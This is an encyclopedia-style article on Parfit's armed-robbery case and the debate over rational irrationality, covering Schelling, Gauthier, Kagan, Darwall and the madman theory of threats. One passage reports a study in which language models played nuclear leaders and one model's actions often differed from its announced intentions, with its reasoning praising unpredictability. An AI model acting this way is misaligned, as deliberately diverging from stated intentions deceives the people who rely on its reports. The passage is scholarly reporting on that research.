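# Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery: when it is rational to make oneself irrational

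## The robbery case and the theory of rationality it tests

Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery is a thought experiment about practical rationality, or what a person has reason to do. It comes from the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). An armed robber threatens a father's children, and the father escapes by taking a drug that makes him briefly insane. Parfit used the story to defend the seemingly contradictory claim that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The claim mattered to him because a well-known theory of rationality, which ties reasons for acting to self-interest, seems to depend on it. The title refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* the father remembers reading.

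### The case

The robber breaks in and hears the father calling the police. The nearest town is far away, so the police cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. The robber orders the father to open the safe where he hoards his gold. He threatens to start shooting the children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

The father decides that handing over the gold would be a mistake, although it is the obvious thing to do. The robber knows that the family could give the police the make and number of his car, so there is a great risk that he will take the gold and then kill them all. Parfit (2001) kept this feature in his brief retelling in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, where the robber may kill everyone even if the father gives in, to lower his chance of being caught.

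Refusing is no better, because the robber may well kill one child to make the father believe his threat to kill the others.

The father concludes that the robber will very probably kill the whole family whether or not he opens the safe. But he has a drug within reach that makes people very irrational for a brief period, and he swallows some before the robber can stop him. Within seconds he is plainly crazy. He reels about the room and says, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tries torture, the father cries out that he is in agony and asks him to carry on. Nothing the robber does will now get the safe open, so he can only run and hope to escape the police. The robber also has less reason to kill, since a man in this state seems unlikely to write down the number of his car.

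The drug is also dangerous, because the father may harm himself or the children before the police come. Parfit thinks this risk is small, as the father has no gun. He puts no figures on any of the risks, and his argument requires only that disaster be less likely if the father takes the drug than if he pays or refuses. A reader who doubts this can change the details, for example by making the drug milder or the robber more ruthless, until it is true.

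### Threats, warnings and the danger to witnesses

The robber endangers the family in two different ways, which can be separated using terms from later in Parfit's chapter. When someone says "I shall do X unless you do Y", Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for the hearer but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. Schelling (1980) had made nearly the same distinction by asking what the speaker would want to do when the time came to act. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would be glad to call them. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not.

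If carrying out a threat would hurt the person making it, the hearer has little reason to believe it. Schelling analysed commitment as a remedy. One party takes a visible, hard-to-reverse step that fixes its own later behaviour in order to change what another party does. For example, a driver who wants the right of way can speed up until he cannot stop in time. If the other driver sees this, she has to yield.

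The robber has taken no such step, so nothing binds him to shoot anyone, and once the five minutes are up he could just as well leave. But he has more than one child to shoot. Schelling pointed out, using cuts in foreign aid as his example, that someone who can break a large threat into a series of smaller ones can carry out the first few to make the rest believable. The robber can do this because he threatens to kill the children "one by one", which is why calling his bluff is so dangerous.

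A commenter on *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a philosophy blog post about the case, objected that shooting a child would not make the robber any worse off, especially if the father has two children. The objection is partly right, because killing the first child could help the robber, and to that extent his words are closer to a warning than to a threat in Parfit's strict sense. But the killing would help him only if it might still persuade the father to open the safe.

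The danger that the robber will kill the family as witnesses is not a threat in Parfit's sense, because killing them would benefit him whether or not the father is open to persuasion. It is hardly a warning either, because the robber has good reason to keep quiet about it. If he announced that he meant to kill the family after taking the gold, the father would have no reason to hand it over. Giving up the gold does not remove the danger, since the robber would then have nothing more to gain by keeping the family alive.

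A promise of silence that the robber could believe might remove it, but the father has no way of making one. Schelling described the same problem in a kidnapping. The kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, the prisoner would gladly agree to say nothing, and both may search desperately for a way to hold the prisoner to his word. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to an act that exposes him to blackmail, or commit one in front of his captor. The father, with five minutes and a gun pointed at his children, cannot arrange anything like this.

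### The Self-interest Theory

Parfit uses this story to test the Self-interest Theory, which he shortens to S. Its central claim is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go, for him, as well as possible. S is a form of rational egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the claim that one ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximizes one's self-interest. This "ought" is not specifically moral. S is also not a psychological theory, since it allows that people can knowingly act against their own interests and implies that they are acting irrationally when they do.

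S leaves open what makes a life go well, and Parfit mentions three answers. On the Hedonistic Theory, it is happiness. On the Desire-Fulfilment Theory, it is getting what one wants over one's whole life. On the Objective List Theory, some things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. All three theories give equal weight to every part of a person's future, so a later benefit counts for less only if it is less likely to arrive.

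S gives a loving father strong reason to save his children, so it is not a doctrine of selfishness. Much of his happiness depends on them, and their deaths would be a catastrophe for him on any of these accounts.

S implies that people act irrationally whenever they do something they believe to be against their own interests. When the outcome depends on chance, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit. Parfit gives the example of an act with a nine-in-ten chance of bringing some benefit *B* and a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth twice as much. Its expected benefit is (9/10 × *B*) − (1/10 × 2*B*), or seven-tenths of *B*. The father reasons about the robber in the same way, but with rough estimates of risk instead of numbers.

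S also has implications about people's dispositions, their settled tendencies to act in certain ways. Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. According to S, this is the supremely rational disposition, but S does not imply that everyone should have it, because a disposition can affect a life apart from the acts it leads to. Someone could choose the best available act on every occasion and still have a worse life than he would have had with a different disposition.

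Parfit distinguishes this from ordinary mistakes. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, but whom the police keep catching, would do better to be honest. He misjudges which acts are good for him, so we learn nothing interesting about S from his case. The interesting cases are people who make no such mistakes and are still worse off.

### Kate

Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who wants above all to write the best books she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, and if it were much weaker, the work would bore her. But the same desire makes her work so hard, and for so long, that she collapses with exhaustion and is then depressed for a time. If she worked a little less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier.

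Kate accepts S and thinks that happiness is what is good for her. She knows that her bouts of overwork are worse for her, so she must regard them as irrational. But if she got rid of the desire that causes them, she would be bored, which would be worse still. S applies to changing or keeping one's motives as it does to any other act. It would therefore be irrational for Kate to weaken her desire, even though it leads her to do some things that are irrational.

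The natural reply is that Kate could keep her love of the work and still stop earlier in the evening, since nobody is forcing her to go on. Parfit imagines Kate answering that she could stop, but would do so only if she cared less about her books. If that is too fatalistic, and an effort of will would sometimes be enough, she can claim instead that stopping would be very hard, given how strong her desire is, and that it would be irrational for her to change the desire to make stopping easier. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it concedes that Kate is open to some criticism.

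Kate's example has a more serious limitation, which Parfit acknowledges, in that it depends on the Hedonistic Theory. If fulfilling her desires is what is good for Kate, a better book may be worth a depression, and her overwork may not be against her interests. For readers who are not hedonists, he gives the example of a driver whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver around would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The stranded man is never self-denying, so he knows he will not pay once he is home. He also cannot lie convincingly, so the other driver knows this too and leaves him there for the night. On every account of what makes a life go well, he would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

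### The objection

For people like Kate and the stranded driver, S is what Parfit calls indirectly self-defeating: they will be less successful in achieving the aim that S gives them if they are never self-denying. Parfit argues that this does not refute S, because the aim it gives them is to have a good life, and being rational matters only so far as it serves that aim or forms part of it. If another disposition would be better for them and they can acquire it, S implies that they should. If they fail to, the bad result is no more the fault of S than a patient's death is the fault of a doctor whose advice he ignored. In *Introduction to the Collection*, which opens a volume of essays on Parfit's book, Sauchelli likewise notes that S does not include the claim that people should never act irrationally.

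This shows that S does not fail in its own terms, but it could still be a theory that nobody should accept. S implies that Kate should knowingly keep herself in a state in which she will do things that are irrational according to S. A critic may well think that such a theory is mistaken somewhere. Perhaps acts that result from a state worth keeping are not irrational after all, or perhaps Kate should not keep herself in a state that leads her to act irrationally.

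Kate's case cannot be used to answer the critic, because it raised the doubt in the first place, and anyone already suspicious of S can count it as further evidence against S. Parfit needed an example in which making oneself irrational is the right thing to do on any plausible theory, including the rivals of S, and he thought the robbery was one. If taking the drug is right for the father on every plausible theory, then it is no special defect in S that it sometimes implies that people should make themselves irrational.

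Parfit called the father's condition "rational irrationality". Bryan Caplan, in *The Logic of Collective Belief*, uses the same phrase for a different idea, that voters have little incentive to be rational about politics. The defence of S is limited. As Sauchelli notes, Parfit tries throughout *Reasons and Persons* to show that S is false, and his case against it, later in the book, rests on other grounds.

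## How becoming irrational defeats the robber's threat

The father's trick comes from a sentence in the book he remembers, *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1960) wrote that a person might evade extortion by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself somewhere remote, getting his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. The drug impairs the victim's mind, while the other methods leave him sane but hard to reach or unable to pay. Schelling listed them together because he regarded rationality as a set of abilities, some of which depend on things outside the head, such as a working hearing aid, a reliable postal service or sensible business partners. People can give up such abilities, and he thought it could be perfectly rational to want to.

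The robbery is Parfit's own story. Schelling's book describes a different problem, in which a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would gladly let him, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Neither is demanding anything, and madness would only make the situation worse.

Schelling analysed a standoff of this kind in which each party gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if he alone attacks, −0.5 if only the other does, and 0 if both do. Suppose everyone knows that one party may attack for no good reason. The other party still does best to hold his fire if the chance of such an attack is below one half, but does better to shoot first if it is above one half. Parfit's father has no gun, so the robber at least has no need to shoot him in self-defence.

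### Losing the power to comply

Schelling's examples from real life are less extreme than the drug. A secret ballot stops a voter from proving how he voted, so someone who threatens him cannot tell whether he complied, and any punishment would be unrelated to his vote. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This gave the pirates' victims a strong reason to refuse, though it seems harsh on them, and pirates who knew of the law had less to gain by demanding tribute.

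Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, also mentioned time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. He raised the idea of a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, to confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to send his demand to. The time lock comes closest to the father's case. If the robber knew that nobody could open the safe until morning, the lock would protect the gold as well as the drug does, without the danger of a madman in the house.

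Schelling warned that defences like these must come before the threatener has committed himself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender can no longer take back the threat. The father takes the drug after the robber has made his threat, but it can still work because the robber has only spoken and can change his mind when he sees that shooting has become pointless. If the robber had bound himself, for instance by arranging for his accomplices to punish him if he backed down, he might shoot the children even though doing so could no longer get him the gold.

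### The robber's calculation

The drug changes what the robber can expect to gain from violence. The figures used here are purely illustrative. Suppose that the gold is worth 100 to the robber and that killing a child costs him 20, counting the longer sentence, the harder police pursuit and any reluctance he feels. Killing a child to get the gold then pays only if

(rise in the chance of getting the gold) × 100 > 20.

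If the gold is worth 100 to the robber and he loses 20 by killing a child, he gains from a killing only if it raises his chance of getting the gold by more than 0.2. A rational father who doubts the threat might have a 0.3 chance of opening the safe, and a 0.9 chance once he has seen a child die. The rise of 0.6 is worth 60, so the robber shoots. If the father is irrational, a killing might raise the chance by only 0.01, which is worth 1, less than the 20 the robber would lose.

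The robber has a reason to shoot only if shooting would make the man more likely to open the safe. A drugged man might open it on a whim, but if there is a one in ten chance that he will do so whether or not anyone dies, the robber has some reason to wait but no reason to shoot.

The robber loses less by torture than by murder. If torture lowers his payoff by 2, it is worthwhile whenever it raises the father's chance of opening the safe by more than 0.02, so he has good reason to try it on a man who may not be completely mad. In Parfit's story he does try it. The drug must therefore make the father almost completely unresponsive, because even a slight remaining fear of pain would make it worthwhile for the robber to continue.

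The danger that the robber will kill the family as witnesses needs a separate calculation. Suppose that there are two children, and that the robber would lose 200 if caught with the gold, 100 from the prison sentence and 100 from the loss of the gold. If the father hands over the gold, killing all three lowers the robber's payoff by 60 but might lower his chance of capture by 0.5, which is worth 100. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the robber kills them, as the father feared.

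If the father takes the drug instead, the robber leaves without the gold and would lose only 100 by being caught. The father is unlikely to remember the car, but the children are still sane and could tell the police its make and number. If they are young, killing them might lower the chance of capture by 0.25. That is worth 25 to the robber, less than the 40 he would lose by killing them, so he lets them live. If they would remember the car as well as their father would have without the drug, killing them is worth 50 and he does it. Parfit claims only that the robber has less reason to kill the father. The drug protects the family against extortion far better than it protects the children from being killed as witnesses.

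### When the drug would fail

The drug protects the family only if the robber can see its effects. If the father took it secretly and then sat quietly in a corner, he would be worse off than without it, because the robber would still shoot the first child and the father would no longer be sane enough to stop him by opening the safe.

The robber must also need the father. If he had a drill that could open the safe, the father's state of mind would make no difference. If the eldest child knew the combination, the robber could threaten her instead, and the father would have to drug her as well.

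The defence works only if the robber cares about costs and benefits. Schelling observed that madmen, like small children, often cannot be controlled by threats. This saves the father, but it also means that nobody can count on deterring a robber who is himself in a rage or on drugs. He may shoot out of frustration when he sees that he will not get the gold.

Even a calculating robber needs a way to escape. Schelling noted that an enemy without any tolerable alternative may react "like a trapped lion". Parfit's robber can run because the police need at least fifteen minutes to reach him. If they were already outside the door, he would want hostages, and the father's madness would not stop him from using the father and his children.

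### Which kind of irrationality works

Schelling denied that people can be ranked on a single scale from rational to irrational. Someone may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, fail to take in messages or act at random, and each of these failings affects a threat differently. A father who could not understand the robber would be safe from extortion, but one who only calculated badly might not be, because he could still fear for his children and might decide that the robber was sure to bring the gold back.

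Parfit's father sounds as if the drug has reversed his preferences, since he begs for the things he dreads. A man who reliably acted against his own interests would be easy to exploit once the robber noticed. The robber could threaten to let the children live unless he got the gold, and the father would hurry to open the safe.

The drug works only if the father's actions stop depending on what the robber does to him. Parfit stipulates this when he says that nothing the robber does will induce the father to open the safe. The father's mad remarks should be read as raving rather than as a new and consistent set of wishes. This immunity does not strictly require madness, since a sane man known to ignore all threats would have it too.

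Schelling had heard secondhand that patients in mental hospitals often seem to make themselves similarly hard to threaten, whether deliberately or by instinct. Some become careless about injury to themselves. Others become unable to hear or understand, or develop a reputation for losing control so often that threats of punishment are useless.

### Pretending to be mad

The father might try to get the same protection by pretending to be mad, which would avoid the danger of real madness and leave him able to look after his children. Schelling thought that a person could sometimes deter a threat by pretending not to understand it or to be too stubborn to heed it, but that real ignorance or stubbornness might work best because it is more convincing. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so a bargainer who wants others to believe something about him often does best to make it true.

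On the illustrative figures, the father's act deters the robber from killing a child only if the robber is more than two-thirds sure that the madness is real. Suppose the robber thinks there is one chance in three that the father is faking. Killing a child would raise the chance of getting the gold by 0.6 if the father is faking and by 0.01 if he is not. The average rise is (1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.01), or about 0.21, which is just enough to make killing worthwhile.

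A father who was only acting would also have to keep up the act under torture, and then while the robber pointed a gun at his child. The drug removes the temptation to give in, but the robber might still mistake real madness for an act. The torture in Parfit's story helps the family by reducing this risk, since a pretender would probably drop the act.

### Madness as a way of making threats

The father uses madness to resist a threat, but most of the literature on useful madness is about people who make threats. Schelling gives the example of a stranger who comes to the door, demands $10 and threatens to stab himself if he is refused. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because a sane man would not carry out this threat and signs of madness make it easier to believe. The father's madness instead makes the robber's threat useless even if everyone believes it.

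*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) traces the use of this idea in international politics. In a 1959 lecture, the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice. Richard Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war". He called this the Madman Theory.

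A madman's threat works only if his victims believe that he will attack if they refuse and leave them alone if they comply. His madness makes the attack more believable, but it can also make them doubt that he will leave them alone. The father avoids this problem because he does not need the robber to trust him, only to believe that threats will not work on him.

McManus argues that the effect depends on the kind of madness. A leader may calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, or may not weigh consequences at all, and either trait may appear only on some issues or in everything the leader does. McManus considers a reputation for extreme preferences about one issue the most useful, since an opponent can give way on that issue without expecting endless further demands. McManus's example is Adolf Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, whose adversaries at first thought he was fanatical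 only about uniting Germans. A leader who seems mad about everything gives opponents a reason to fight now, before he becomes stronger.

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. After correcting a coding error, McManus (2020) reported little support for the Madman Theory. The data covered more than 62,000 yearly pairings of leaders and 759 military disputes. Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had strong reputations for madness. When such leaders started disputes, their targets were more likely to respond with military action. A slight reputation for madness seemed to help in disputes, but only for leaders whose countries were militarily weaker than their opponents.

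The finding that supposedly mad leaders attract more disputes may not apply to the father's plan, because the robber needs the father to open the safe and has little to fear from an unarmed man who will soon be sane again. A state can often attack another without needing anything from its leader, and it may fear what a mad leader will do in later years. The finding is also a correlation, so it cannot establish that the leaders' reputations caused the disputes.

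In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats in simulated nuclear crises between three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from that intention.

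Gemini came closest to Nixon's strategy. Its actions matched its announcements only about half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for the other two models, and its written reasoning described unpredictability as useful. It won 33% of its games against the other models, the lowest rate of the three. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely worked for any of the models. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the next move.

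These results are weak evidence about madness as a strategy. Each model played only twelve games against the others, and Gemini's four wins are not far from GPT-5.2's six. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with an "intuitive with bravado" decision-making style. Gemini used that phrase when explaining its tactics, so part of its madness came from the role it was given. However, Payne found that the models' styles persisted whichever side they played. The rules also discouraged backing down, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory. The simulation has no bearing on the father's method, since neither side could make itself unable to give in.

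## Whether acts done under the drug are rational

The father is sane when he swallows the drug, and his choice should count as rational on any plausible theory of rationality. His acts under the drug are harder to judge. In Parfit's later discussion of the case, the drugged man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thought these acts plainly irrational, but the philosopher David Gauthier thought them rational because they come from a state that benefits the father.

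### What Parfit concluded from the robbery

Parfit used the robbery to show that S is not the only theory that implies people should sometimes make themselves irrational. He also used it to answer the complaint that S requires the impossible, since Kate cannot both have the desires that are best for her and avoid every irrational act. The father is in the same position on any plausible theory. It would be irrational for him to refuse the drug, and if he takes it he will act irrationally until it wears off.

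The complaint relies on the principle that someone ought to do something only if he can. Parfit replied that an act is impossible for someone, in the relevant sense, only if he would fail to do it whatever his desires and dispositions were. In this sense, the drugged father could leave his manuscripts alone, because only his deranged desires stop him. So he can be criticized for burning them, even though nobody in his state could act sanely the whole time.

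Parfit also used the case against a general claim that he called (G1). According to (G1), if it is rational for someone to give himself a certain motive, and would be irrational for him to get rid of it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. The father's madness meets both conditions while the robber is in the house. If the father had an antidote, he would be foolish to take it before the robber left. Yet he acts very irrationally in that time, so Parfit rejected (G1) and described the case as one of rational irrationality.

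This argument works only for readers who agree that the drugged man's acts are irrational. Gauthier disagreed, basing his view on a theory about promises.

### Gauthier's case for judging dispositions

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts an example from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together than if each worked alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Like the stranded driver, the first farmer loses because other people can tell he will always do what is best for himself.

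Gauthier concluded that the usual account of rational action must be wrong. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he called a disposition rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as he would with any other, and an act rational if it expresses such a disposition. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, puts the inference in terms of intentions: if forming an intention is best for someone, the intention is rational, and so is the act he intends, even if the act itself is not best for him. On this view, the farmer should promise to help and then keep his promise.

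Parfit could agree that the farmer should become a man of his word and still hold that keeping his word is irrational. Gauthier thought this position depends on a false comparison between acts and beliefs. A belief can be useful but false, because its truth does not depend on how anyone reasons. Gauthier denied that acts have any such independent standard. On his view, we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on a person's life, including the agreements it makes possible, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating supports it.

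Gauthier applied this to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich and shrewd scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if he then believes that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. Kavka thought that drinking it would be irrational, because she would already have the money by morning. Gauthier thought that she should drink it. He argued that she would gladly let someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube set to release the toxin into her mouth, if this would convince the scholar, and that deciding to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night.

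The comparison shows that she has good reason to form the intention if she can, which Kavka's side can accept, but not that she should drink if she wakes up free and with the money in the bank. The woman on the couch, like the father, does something sensible in the evening that prevents her from making the decision later.

### Kagan's objection and the fatal coconut

Gauthier originally argued from S. People who cannot hide their intentions will each do better if they believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. S therefore implies that people should try to acquire this belief, and Gauthier inferred that the belief is true.

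Parfit credited the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection. The belief about promises contradicts S, so if S is true, the belief is false. If S is false, it does not matter what S implies people should believe. In either case, S gives the belief no support.

Parfit thought this was a strong objection, but some people he knew were not convinced, so he added an example about threats. Everyone in the example is transparent, meaning they cannot deceive others about their intentions and dispositions. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. A threat-ignorer always ignores threats, even when he knows this will be worse for him.

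In Parfit's story My Slavery, two transparent people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could destroy the island. He forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in.

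The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, because the bomber would see the change and know that any further threat would end in his own death. Parfit supposes that the slave can change only if he also comes to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. The bomber might still threaten him, but this risk is small and slavery is so wretched that S implies he should take the risk.

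In the sequel, How I End My Slavery, both men have bad luck. The bomber forgets for a moment that his slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut the slave has just picked. The slave knows the threat is real, but he acts on his new belief and refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit rejected a claim he called (G2): if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that acting in a certain way is rational, then acting in that way is rational. It was rational for the slave to acquire his belief about threats, but it is irrational to die over a coconut when this helps nobody, so (G2) is false. Parfit did not conclude that keeping a costly promise is irrational. There may be grounds for thinking it rational, but the usefulness of the belief is not one of them.

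Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, points out that Gauthier had his own reasons for rejecting (G2). Someone prone to wishful thinking may benefit from following a rule that discounts his hopes, but the rule only corrects for his weakness, so it does not determine which acts are rational. Gauthier therefore relied on a narrower claim, which Darwall names the Inheritance Principle: if a *fully rational* person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are her choices. The coconut case is a problem for this claim too, because the slave's trouble does not come from any weakness in his reasoning.

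Darwall also argues that Gauthier can escape Kagan's objection without starting from S. Gauthier can say from the outset that we should judge dispositions by their benefits, and that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions. Parfit accepted that Gauthier had later argued in this more direct way, but thought that he still relied on the benefits of believing his theory. Benefits cannot make a belief true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that acts are rational only when the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would still be false. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the rewards of a belief, but it does not answer the claim in *Assure and Threaten* that acts have no standard of rationality apart from good deliberation.

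### Three versions of Gauthier's view

Gauthier at first accepted that the slave should refuse to hand over the coconut. He later changed his mind, and Parfit distinguished three versions of the view that he might hold:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
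- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better.

The slave had good reason to become a threat-ignorer, so (A) implies that he should die rather than hand over the coconut. (B) allows him to hand it over, because he now knows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a disaster for him.

The move to (B) has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrated with another farming example. If the neighbour does not help, the farmer gets 5 and the neighbour gets 9. If they help each other, the neighbour gets 10, while the farmer has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting 0. A firm promise of help is worth making, because the farmer can then expect (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0), or 6.4. But if his luck is bad, he would have done better never to promise, and (B) no longer supports keeping his word. He can therefore honestly promise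 to help only if his luck is good. That promise is worth only 0.8 × 10, or 8, to the neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping and so stays at home.

Parfit challenged (B) with a different version of the island story, in which the slave would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition has therefore been good for him on the whole, even if it kills him today, so (B) implies that he should refuse to give up the coconut. To rule out the thought that death is better than slavery, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the man to try to lose his disposition, and it is hard to see why acting on it would still be rational.

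(C) avoids this result, since being a threat-ignorer no longer benefits the man. (C) also fits what Gauthier said about the robbery, where madness benefits the father for as long as the robber is in the house. But it undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps the stranded driver while he is asking for a lift. When he gets home and has to pay, it may only cost him money, and (C) then gives him no reason to keep his word.

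Gauthier could keep (B) and accept that the man on the beach should die. Parfit conceded that loyalty to a past commitment has some appeal when someone has gained from being trustworthy, but he saw none when the commitment is to ignore threats and keeping it means dying.

### Lewis on nuclear retaliation

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis discussed the same problem from the side of the person making the threat. In the paradox of deterrence he described, the best way to prevent an attack may be to form a genuine intention to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would only inflict further, useless harm. According to Parfit, Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational but denied that carrying it out would be.

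Gauthier replied that someone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answered that the policy does not require them. Deterrence needs only the intention to retaliate, and if it succeeds, nobody retaliates. The father does have to expect to act madly, but these acts may be an unwelcome side effect of the state that protects his family. He can accept them as a patient accepts the nausea a medicine causes, without seeing anything good in them.

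Gauthier also argued that people could not form the intention to retaliate if they thought retaliation irrational. The same is not true of every disposition. In the robbery, the father becomes disposed to act in ways he does not think rational, though he needs a drug to do so. Parfit allowed that people without such a drug might find it easier to form a useful intention if they believed that acting on it was rational. But he doubted that they could easily persuade themselves that a pointless and suicidal attack was rational.

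By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his defence of deterrence. When a promise works, the person who made it usually keeps it and is still better off than if he had never made it, but carrying out a failed threat usually leaves a person worse off than if he had never threatened. Gauthier now thought it could be rational to carry out a failed threat only as part of a policy whose benefits outweighed its harms. This rules out what he called an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out.

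Gauthier came to agree with Lewis that suicidal retaliation is irrational. But while Lewis thought that a rational person might still intend to retaliate, Gauthier thought that she could not, because she would know that she would have no reason to do it when the time came.

### The robber who already knows

Gauthier answered Parfit's robbery case in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (1997), a collection of critical essays. According to Parfit, Gauthier objected that the father's crazy acts benefit the father, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. On this view, the acts are rational on any theory, including S, so the case is not one of rational irrationality.

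Parfit responded by changing the story. The robber now sees the father take the drug and knows what it does, so the father doesn't need to prove that he is mad, and burning his manuscripts only does harm. Gauthier's theory still implies that the burning is rational, as long as the harm is smaller than the benefit of being mad. Gauthier would not have to say the same if the father killed his children. But his theory could still count an act as rational when the father does it precisely because he believes it is irrational. Parfit found this very hard to believe.

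He may not have needed to change the story. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit distinguishes what people have reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into a canal although he has no reason to. The drugged father, conversely, can have a reason to do something that is irrational for him to do. He has a reason to rave, because raving will drive the robber away, but that is not why he raves. He begs the robber to kill his children because he loves them, which makes no sense even given his own beliefs.

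Gauthier accepted the implication of the revised case, so the case does not refute him. According to Parfit, he called the father's insanity the rational disposition and the resulting acts "rational actions". He admitted that this might sound wrong but said that "rationality" was a technical term for both of them. Parfit replied that he himself was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier could not simply be stipulating a new one, since Gauthier also claimed that the robbery shows our ordinary ideas about rationality to be mistaken. The revision removes the good effects that had let Gauthier call the acts rational on ordinary grounds, so anyone who still agrees with him has to rely on his theory alone.

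Darwall had already suggested a way for Gauthier to avoid this. Gauthier's argument about promises concerns people who choose according to a principle, such as keeping agreements that benefit everyone. The drugged man follows no recognizable principle, so Gauthier could have agreed with Parfit that the man's acts are irrational while still claiming that it is rational to keep promises. This seems a better answer than the one he gave, but it would not help him with the coconut case, because "always ignore threats" is a principle and the slave follows it with a clear head. The island story is therefore a more serious problem for Gauthier than the robbery.

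Darwall describes the drug as producing random behaviour, which raises a difficulty for Parfit as well. If the father only thrashed about, his movements would be neither rational nor irrational, and they would be irrelevant to (G1), which concerns people who act on motives. Parfit needs a man who still acts for his own reasons, however deranged, but whom the robber cannot influence. Such a man is possible, since someone could burn his papers for a mad reason while ignoring a gun.

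### Acts, dispositions and success

Darwall traces the dispute to two ways of building a theory of rationality. Parfit's defence of S starts from the aim that one's life go well and judges both acts and dispositions by how well they serve it. A disposition can therefore serve the aim even if some of the acts it produces do not. Gauthier starts from an idea of the rational person and calls an act rational if such a person would choose it.

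Darwall objects that Gauthier also defines the rational person by how well her dispositions serve her aims. If a disposition is rational because it serves those aims, it is unclear why an act should not be rational for the same reason, as S implies. Utilitarians who judge acts by useful rules face the same question when breaking a rule would do more good. Darwall instead describes the rational person without reference to any such aim, as someone who governs herself by principles she could choose impartially for everyone. This removes the tension but abandons Gauthier's hope of deriving morality from each person's own interests.

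Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, defends a view closer to Gauthier's original idea. He draws on Schelling's work on coordination. In one example, two people in separate rooms win a prize if both name the same side of a coin. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, but most people say "heads" and so do better. Schelling thought that a rule that works this well is rational even if nobody can derive it from first principles. Greene likewise holds that decisions are rational if they reliably produce what is valuable, given the agent's beliefs. He concludes that people should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, even when another act looks better now.

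This kind of theory supports paying the driver who rescued the stranded man, because the best plan in the desert was to accept the lift and pay for it. It need not support everything the father does under the drug. The rescuer stops only if he expects to be paid, whereas the robber in Parfit's revised case needs to expect only that the safe will stay shut. The theory could therefore imply that refusing to open the safe is rational but burning the manuscripts is not, because burning them contributes nothing to the plan.

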